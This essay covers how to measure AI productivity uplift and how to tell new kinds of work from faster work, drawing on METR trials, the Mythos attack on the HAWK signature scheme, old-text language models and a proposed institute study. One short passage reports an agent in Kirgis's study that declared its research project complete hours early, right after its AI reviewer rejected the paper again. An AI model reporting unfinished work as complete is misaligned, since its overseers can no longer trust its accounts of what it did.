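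METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks AI probably helped more than this, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

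The follow-up was badly suited to finding qualitative gains, because measuring how much AI speeds up a task requires people to do similar tasks without AI. Tasks that nobody can do without AI are therefore missing from the data.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. The pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, but they couldn't choose new ones either, so a trial like this can't show what people would decide to do because they have AI.

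The 2026 survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed a value uplift of at least ten on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. The staff may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may give it too much weight.

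Productivity estimates for Anthropic's staff vary just as widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that AI gave them about four times as much output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a tentative guess that they work about 1.55 times as fast, whereas Kwa (2026) derived a productivity uplift of more than 2x from the eightfold rise in code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made developers more productive at coding, but that the firms' software output did not rise to match.

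### An 80-hour job done in one hour

One developer's answer to the Microsoft survey could easily be misread as describing only a large time saving. The developer had tedious updates to make on websites that offered no direct way to automate them, so someone would have had to click through the pages by hand. With AI, the developer spent an hour writing a script that did 80 hours of this clicking. Without AI, the pages would have stayed out of date, because the developer would never have spent 80 hours on them, and writing the script would probably have taken 30 hours, which was also too long to be worthwhile.

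The developer's choices indicate what the updates were worth. They were willing to spend one hour on them but would not have spent 30, so the updates were worth at least one hour of their other work and less than 30. After subtracting the hour spent on the script, the developer gained between zero and 29 hours. As with the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic, it would be wrong to count the whole difference, here 79 hours, as time saved. The 80-hour figure doesn't narrow the range, because there was already a quicker way to do the job.

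If the developer spent the other 39 hours of that week on ordinary work without AI, counting the script as 80 hours gives a speed uplift of almost 3 for the week (119 ÷ 40). But the value uplift is between 1 and about 1.7 (69 ÷ 40). The developer could honestly report working almost three times as fast even if the week was only slightly more valuable than usual.

These limits assume that the developer judged the value of the updates correctly. Perhaps it hadn't occurred to them to write a script until AI made it easy. The updates might also have been worth more to other people at Microsoft. If ten teams relied on those pages, the company might have been happy to pay for 30 hours of work. The gain would then be larger but still quantitative, because one person could have written the script in less than a week.

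Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each change to the code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, but a few engineers could, or one engineer over several days. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

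### What a task is worth if nobody could do it before

If there had been no way to write the script without AI, the speed uplift would have been infinite, even though the script's value would have been finite. Economists face the same problem with a new product, which nobody could have bought at any price the year before. They ask how much of it people would buy at each possible price. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) apply this method to AI by treating the time a task takes as its price.

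For example, a research team might want dashboards for its data. It would make one if a dashboard took eight hours, a second if they took six hours each, a third at four hours and a fourth at two. The four dashboards are therefore worth 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 hours of the team's time. If the team can make each one in an hour with AI, it spends four hours for a net gain of 16.

| Time per dashboard without AI | Apparent saving on four dashboards | Real gain |
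|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 hours | 16 hours |
| 100 hours | 396 hours | 16 hours |
| Impossible without AI | Infinite | 16 hours |

At ten hours each, the team already made no dashboards, so it would lose nothing if they took even longer. A demand curve shows how many dashboards the team would make at each number of hours per dashboard. The real gain is the area under this curve between the new time and the old one. The curve reaches zero just above eight hours, so times beyond that add no area. A measure based on the team's old tasks makes the opposite mistake and values the dashboards at zero, because the team made none before it had AI. Cunningham (2025) therefore recommends tracing the whole curve when time savings are large.

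Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. One of the two now uses AI to build personal apps in minutes, when each would once have taken months. He made almost none before, which they see as a sign that the apps weren't worth much compared with the time they used to take.

That inference gets weaker the more work a task used to take. If someone refused to spend months on an app, we can conclude only that it was worth less to them than months of work, and it could still be valuable. If a task was impossible, we can't conclude anything about its value from the fact that nobody did it. People in 1900 did not take penicillin, for example, but they would have valued it highly.

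Past choices therefore put no upper limit on the value of a true qualitative gain. Speed uplift does not measure that value either, because it is infinite for any newly possible task, whether trivial or important. Asking what people would give up to keep the new ability is more informative. METR asked its respondents how much pay they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit of their employees' work, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. It suggests that a future survey make the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

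## How to tell a new kind of work from a faster one

People who would give up nearly a third of their pay to keep AI must value it, but perhaps only for the time it saves. To find out whether AI has made a new kind of work possible, we need evidence about what people would have achieved without it. Six tests can help provide it. Researchers can apply some of them to a finished result, using records and interviews, but others require an experiment that starts before the work begins.

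### Replacement: how many people would it take?

In the simplest test, a panel of specialists estimates how many unaided experts would have been needed to match the result, and how many years they would have taken. The panel then repeats the estimate with ten times as many experts. The gain is quantitative if ten people could have done the work in a year, and qualitative if no team that anyone could realistically hire would have succeeded. The case for a qualitative gain is strongest when the panel thinks adding more people would never have been enough.

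Such estimates can easily be too low, because a finished result doesn't show the attempts that failed. METR (2026) found this when it studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It had an AI model estimate from the code and related discussion how long each improvement had taken, then compared six of the estimates with what the contributors remembered. One contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small change, which the AI model estimated had taken about seven hours. Its total for all six was 37 per cent below the contributors' total. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

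An estimate that is too low makes a qualitative gain look quantitative. A panel will estimate too high, and make the opposite mistake, if it overlooks a shortcut that people might have found, like the host's way of seating a hundred guests. To find out whether a panel tends to estimate too high or too low, researchers could include some older discoveries for which they know how much work people did.

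### Effort curves: do people level off?

Researchers can also measure how far people get with more time. METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, is a good example. It has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster, and each has a continuous score, so partial progress counts. METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave AI agents the same tasks. With a budget of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. METR combined shorter attempts to reach the 32-hour total, so nobody worked on one task for that long.

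A test that stopped at two hours would have made the agents look far better than people. METR uses a model of apple-picking to explain why people later overtook them. If agents can find only certain types of improvement, they pick those quickly and then run out, while people keep finding others.

To test for a qualitative gain, researchers would compare people working with AI to people working without it. If the unaided group's scores keep rising with more time and would match the aided group's within a realistic period, AI has only saved time. If the unaided group's scores level off below the aided group's, and neither more time nor more people raises them, the gain is probably qualitative.

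RE-Bench is now too easy for this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* converts METR's published results into passes and failures, and reports a 97 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. The NanoGPT speedrun has no maximum score, since someone can always try to beat the latest record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent reduction took about 16 hours of human work, and that this hardly changed as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so human progress shows no sign of levelling off yet.

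METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. Two made no real progress. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. At the estimated rate, a person could match that in roughly 24 hours, but the rate is very uncertain. The trial also did not include newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

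METR has not yet measured the curve that matters most here, which is how far people get when they work with the agents. It thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be very informative but difficult to organise.

A curve can also flatten because the person or agent stopped trying. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) shows that when agents choose when to stop, their curves reflect persistence as well as progress. In Kirgis and colleagues' six-day study of open-ended research, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. Persistence alone may not help much. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' scores typically stopped rising after about nine hours, and the agents spent most of the remaining time retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

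People give up too, especially if they earn the same whether or not their score improves. Researchers could pay for each improvement and, when progress stops, hand the notes to somebody new. If several new people get stuck at the same score, that score is more likely to be a real limit.

### Age and attempts: the attack on HAWK

If a problem has been open for a long time, past attempts to solve it may show what people can do without AI. Researchers can find out when the problem became known, how many able people worked on it and how close they came. If many of them tried for decades and got nowhere, a solution found with AI probably reflects a new kind of work. If hardly anyone had tried, or people were already close, AI may only have made the solution arrive sooner.

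The attack on HAWK shows why it matters how close people had come to finding it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. Quantum computers could one day forge most of the signatures now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for new schemes that would resist them. By May 2026, HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates left. It works by disguising a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures.

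In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

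According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, one of the two proposed versions, from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup>. That is more than four trillion times fewer, but the attack is still impractical. Against a smaller version meant for testing, it takes less than four hours on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, because making it secure again would have made it too inefficient to compete.

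Two years of review against 60 hours of work is weaker evidence of a qualitative gain than it sounds, because the attack builds on a published result. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits. A square grid, for instance, looks the same after a quarter turn. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry in the disguised grid. Pulles presented the work at NIST's own conference that September. Mythos found a suitable symmetry, and the attack in Straznickas and Weis (2026) then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the key.

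Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports van Gent's view that only "one modest step" had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes another attack on HAWK, in a preprint dated 17 July, that uses a different and weaker method. One cryptographer attributed it to GPT-5.6.

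So the relevant period is the roughly 13 months between van Gent and Pulles's paper and June 2026, when Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack, rather than the full two years of review. By this test, the gain looks quantitative. Specialists would probably have found the missing step before long, although the step may look smaller to them now that they know the answer. We also don't know whether the person who found it later that week already knew that an attack existed, which would have made the search easier. The Anthropic researcher gained more than the field did, because someone who isn't an expert on lattices would have had little chance of finding the attack alone.

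A problem's age alone doesn't show whether many people failed to improve on the best solution or few people tried. Anthropic also used Mythos to improve a 2013 attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Both the old attack and the new one are hopelessly impractical, so cryptographers may have had little reason to spend those 13 years looking for a faster one.

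### Removal: what can each partner do alone?

In experiments on human-AI synergy, researchers give the same task to a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. But the gain is qualitative only if the pair does something that neither could do alone with any realistic amount of time and money. If the person could have done it more slowly, the gain is quantitative, and if the AI could have done it alone, the work is automation.

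People can easily mistake automation for teamwork. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people tried to reproduce the results of research papers, 25 times by hand and 25 times with an AI agent. Five attempts by hand reached the three-hour time limit, and no attempts with the agent did. But in 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did everything by itself once a person had set it up and started it.

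It can be hard to decide what counts as the AI working alone. When the Anthropic researcher first asked Mythos to improve on the known attacks on AES, the model replied that there was nothing easy to find. It later worked for three days with only three substantive prompts, none of which contained cryptography. The researcher told it to look for new attacks, stick with AES and ignore low-hanging fruit. Mythos would probably have stopped without the researcher, but a very simple program could have sent similar messages. METR's software for the NanoGPT trial automatically prompted agents to continue when they stopped early. A fair test of AI alone should include a program like that, so that a person doesn't get credit for a discovery just for telling the model to keep going.

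### Retention: what remains without the AI?

Researchers can test people without AI, let them work with it for a few months, then take it away and test them again on new problems. A comparison group practises for as long without AI. If the people who used AI can solve problems that no comparable group could solve before, they have learned a new way to think. If they return to their old level, the AI may only have made them faster while they had it.

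But people can also lose a new kind of ability when they lose the tool. An astronomer can't see distant galaxies without a telescope, and biologists without AlphaFold couldn't predict millions of protein shapes in their heads. If people fail without the tool, that shows they haven't absorbed the ability, but the ability may still have been new.

The test can go wrong in the other direction if people's skills fade while they use AI. Someone who can't do a task alone after a year of AI help may have been able to do it before. Without a test from before the person used AI, researchers could mistake this dependence for an ability that only AI makes possible.

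### Held-back knowledge: general relativity from 1911

In early 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant this as a test for human-level general intelligence, but it can also show whether AI can find new concepts. Researchers could use other past discoveries, such as Gettier's argument about knowledge, in the same way. They could also pair the system with a person who doesn't know the discovery.

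The most impressive result would be for the system to make a discovery that took people decades after they had everything they needed to make it. If the system finds only things that people found within a year or two of that point, it may just be doing familiar work faster. Even a complete success would show only that a system is capable of that kind of idea, not that people needed AI to have it, because unaided people made every discovery that researchers could use as a test.

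AlphaZero has passed a version of this test by arriving at many human chess concepts on its own. But it could play millions of games and find out who won each one. A system that has only the physics of 1911 can't run experiments to check its theories.

Several groups have trained language models on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models whose training data end in years from 1875 to 1930. One of the largest models of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). To see whether it could learn something new, they showed it examples of computer programs and asked it to write others. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

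The later texts are hard to keep out. Talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its makers had tried to filter out anything written after 1930. The standard version of another model, GPT-1900, was trained on some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a version trained without that data. If a model like these produced a theory from after its cutoff date, researchers would first have to rule out that its training data had mentioned the theory.

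We would not learn much from a failure either. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, which nobody would expect to discover general relativity. The result would also depend on the cutoff date and the question. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and calculated that gravity should bend light, so a model trained on his German papers would have a head start. Asking it for a new theory of gravity would be another large hint.

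Nobody has yet announced a model that passes Hassabis's test. A more practical version would use a current model and results that people have found but not yet published, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The model would be much stronger, and researchers would not have to filter out a century of later text. They would still have to make sure that drafts and private conversations about the results had not reached the model's training data. The dispute over whether data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work helped OpenAI's models shows how hard that can be.

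### Why papers, citations and surprise are weak evidence

Paper counts measure the volume of work but don't show whether it is a new kind of work. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but they could have done this by writing more papers of the usual kind. In the NanoGPT trial, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly by changing the same few settings, and made training only about 1 per cent faster.

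Citation-based measures of disruption are meant to detect work that replaces what came before, on the assumption that people stop citing old work once they have a better approach. Suppose that, of 100 later papers, 70 cite a new paper but none of its sources, 20 cite both, and 10 cite only the sources. The usual score is then (70 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

These scores take years to settle, and they depend on how people write and cite papers. Papers that discuss the attack on HAWK will probably also cite van Gent and Pulles, because the attack uses their method. Those citations will lower the attack's score even if no unaided person could have found the missing symmetry. A paper that lists no sources gets a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it, since nobody can cite both it and its sources. The Riemann proof could not be scored because Alpöge released it without a paper.

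Experts' surprise is weak evidence of a new kind of work because it depends on what they expected. They may be surprised that a machine had an idea even if they think a person could have had it too. The speedrun's maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's changes the "coolest one" in the trial, but METR describes it as the sort of improvement that humans often contribute. Experts' ratings of novelty can also fall once researchers have carried out an idea, as they did for the AI's ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

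### Five cases scored

The table applies the six tests to HAWK and four cases from earlier sections. "Automation" means the AI did, or could have done, nearly all of the work alone.

| Test | HAWK attack | Navier–Stokes agents | Riemann proof | Chess concepts | One-hour script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Quantitative | Unknown | Qualitative | Unknown | Quantitative |
| Effort curves | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
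| Age and attempts | Quantitative | Mixed | Qualitative | Unknown | Quantitative |
| Removal | Automation | Automation | Unknown | Automation | Quantitative |
| Retention | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Leans qualitative | Unknown |
| Held-back knowledge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Passed by AlphaZero | Does not apply |

The Riemann proof is the strongest candidate for a new kind of work, because mathematicians had been trying to find a proof for 167 years. But nobody knows whether Claude could have found it without Alpöge's guidance. The age of the Navier–Stokes problem is mixed evidence, because the problem was about 90 years old but few people had pursued the approach that worked.

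The chess result counts as automation on the removal test because the correct answers were AlphaZero's moves, so it would have solved every puzzle. On the retention test, the result leans towards a qualitative change because the grandmasters solved more of the new puzzles without help, though there was no comparison group or later test. The script's author could have written it without AI in about 30 hours.

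Sixteen of the 30 cells are unknown. Twelve of these are for effort curves, retention and held-back knowledge, which researchers usually have to plan for in advance.

### A study that an institute could run in a year

An institute that works on strategy could fill some of these gaps by giving the same questions to four teams at the same time:

- two people with AI
- two people without AI
- eight people without AI
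- AI alone, with a program that tells it to continue if it stops early

The unaided teams would have libraries, spreadsheets and ordinary search engines with AI-written answers switched off. Each question needs 12 people, so 24 people could work on two questions at once and cover 12 questions in six rounds of four weeks. The institute would assign people to teams at random, except that everyone would spend exactly one round with AI. The study would take 576 weeks of work, or about 12 working years, and cost $1.8 million in salaries at $150,000 a year each.

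Before recruiting anyone, the institute would have an outside panel write and seal the questions. Six could be questions whose answers the panel already knows from unpublished research or will learn before the year ends. Four could be open strategic questions, such as whether to seek a treaty on asteroid mining now. For the other two, the panel would choose only a subject and let each team find its own question, because otherwise the study would miss any gain that comes from asking something new.

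Fixed questions also prevent a problem that damaged METR's follow-up trial, in which developers held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. Some people may still refuse to spend five rounds without AI, so the institute would need to pay them well. METR notes that randomised trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people want to do will take longer without it.

Each team would submit a draft every week. An editor would put all the drafts into the same format, and three specialists would score them without knowing the team or the week. The weekly scores would give an effort curve for each team. The specialists would also guess which drafts involved AI, and if they were usually right, the judging wasn't really blind. Because readers can be too easily impressed, someone else would spend two days checking each final report for mistakes and verifying its sources.

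If eight people without AI do as well as two people with it, the gain is quantitative, since the institute could get the same result by hiring more staff. If the pair with AI does better than the eight, and the eight do hardly better than two people without AI, hiring more staff may not be enough. That would be evidence of a qualitative gain, unless the eight organised themselves badly. If AI alone does as well as the pair with AI, the gain comes from automation.

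Twelve questions are enough to detect only a large difference. If the pair and the team of eight were equally good, the pair would win at least ten of the twelve comparisons only about 2 per cent of the time, but a smaller lead could easily be luck.

The institute could test retention at little extra cost by having everyone spend a day after each round working alone, without AI, on a new problem. Since people have their AI round at different, randomly chosen times, the institute could compare those who have already had it with those who haven't.

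A government could afford far more than eight people for four weeks. If the pair wins clearly on some questions, the institute should give those questions to a new team of 30 unaided people for two months. That would cost about another $750,000 and could still fit within the year if the judges score the drafts as they arrive. If the 30 people reach the pair's score, the gain was quantitative. If they level off below it, the institute would have much better evidence that the pair did something unaided people could not.
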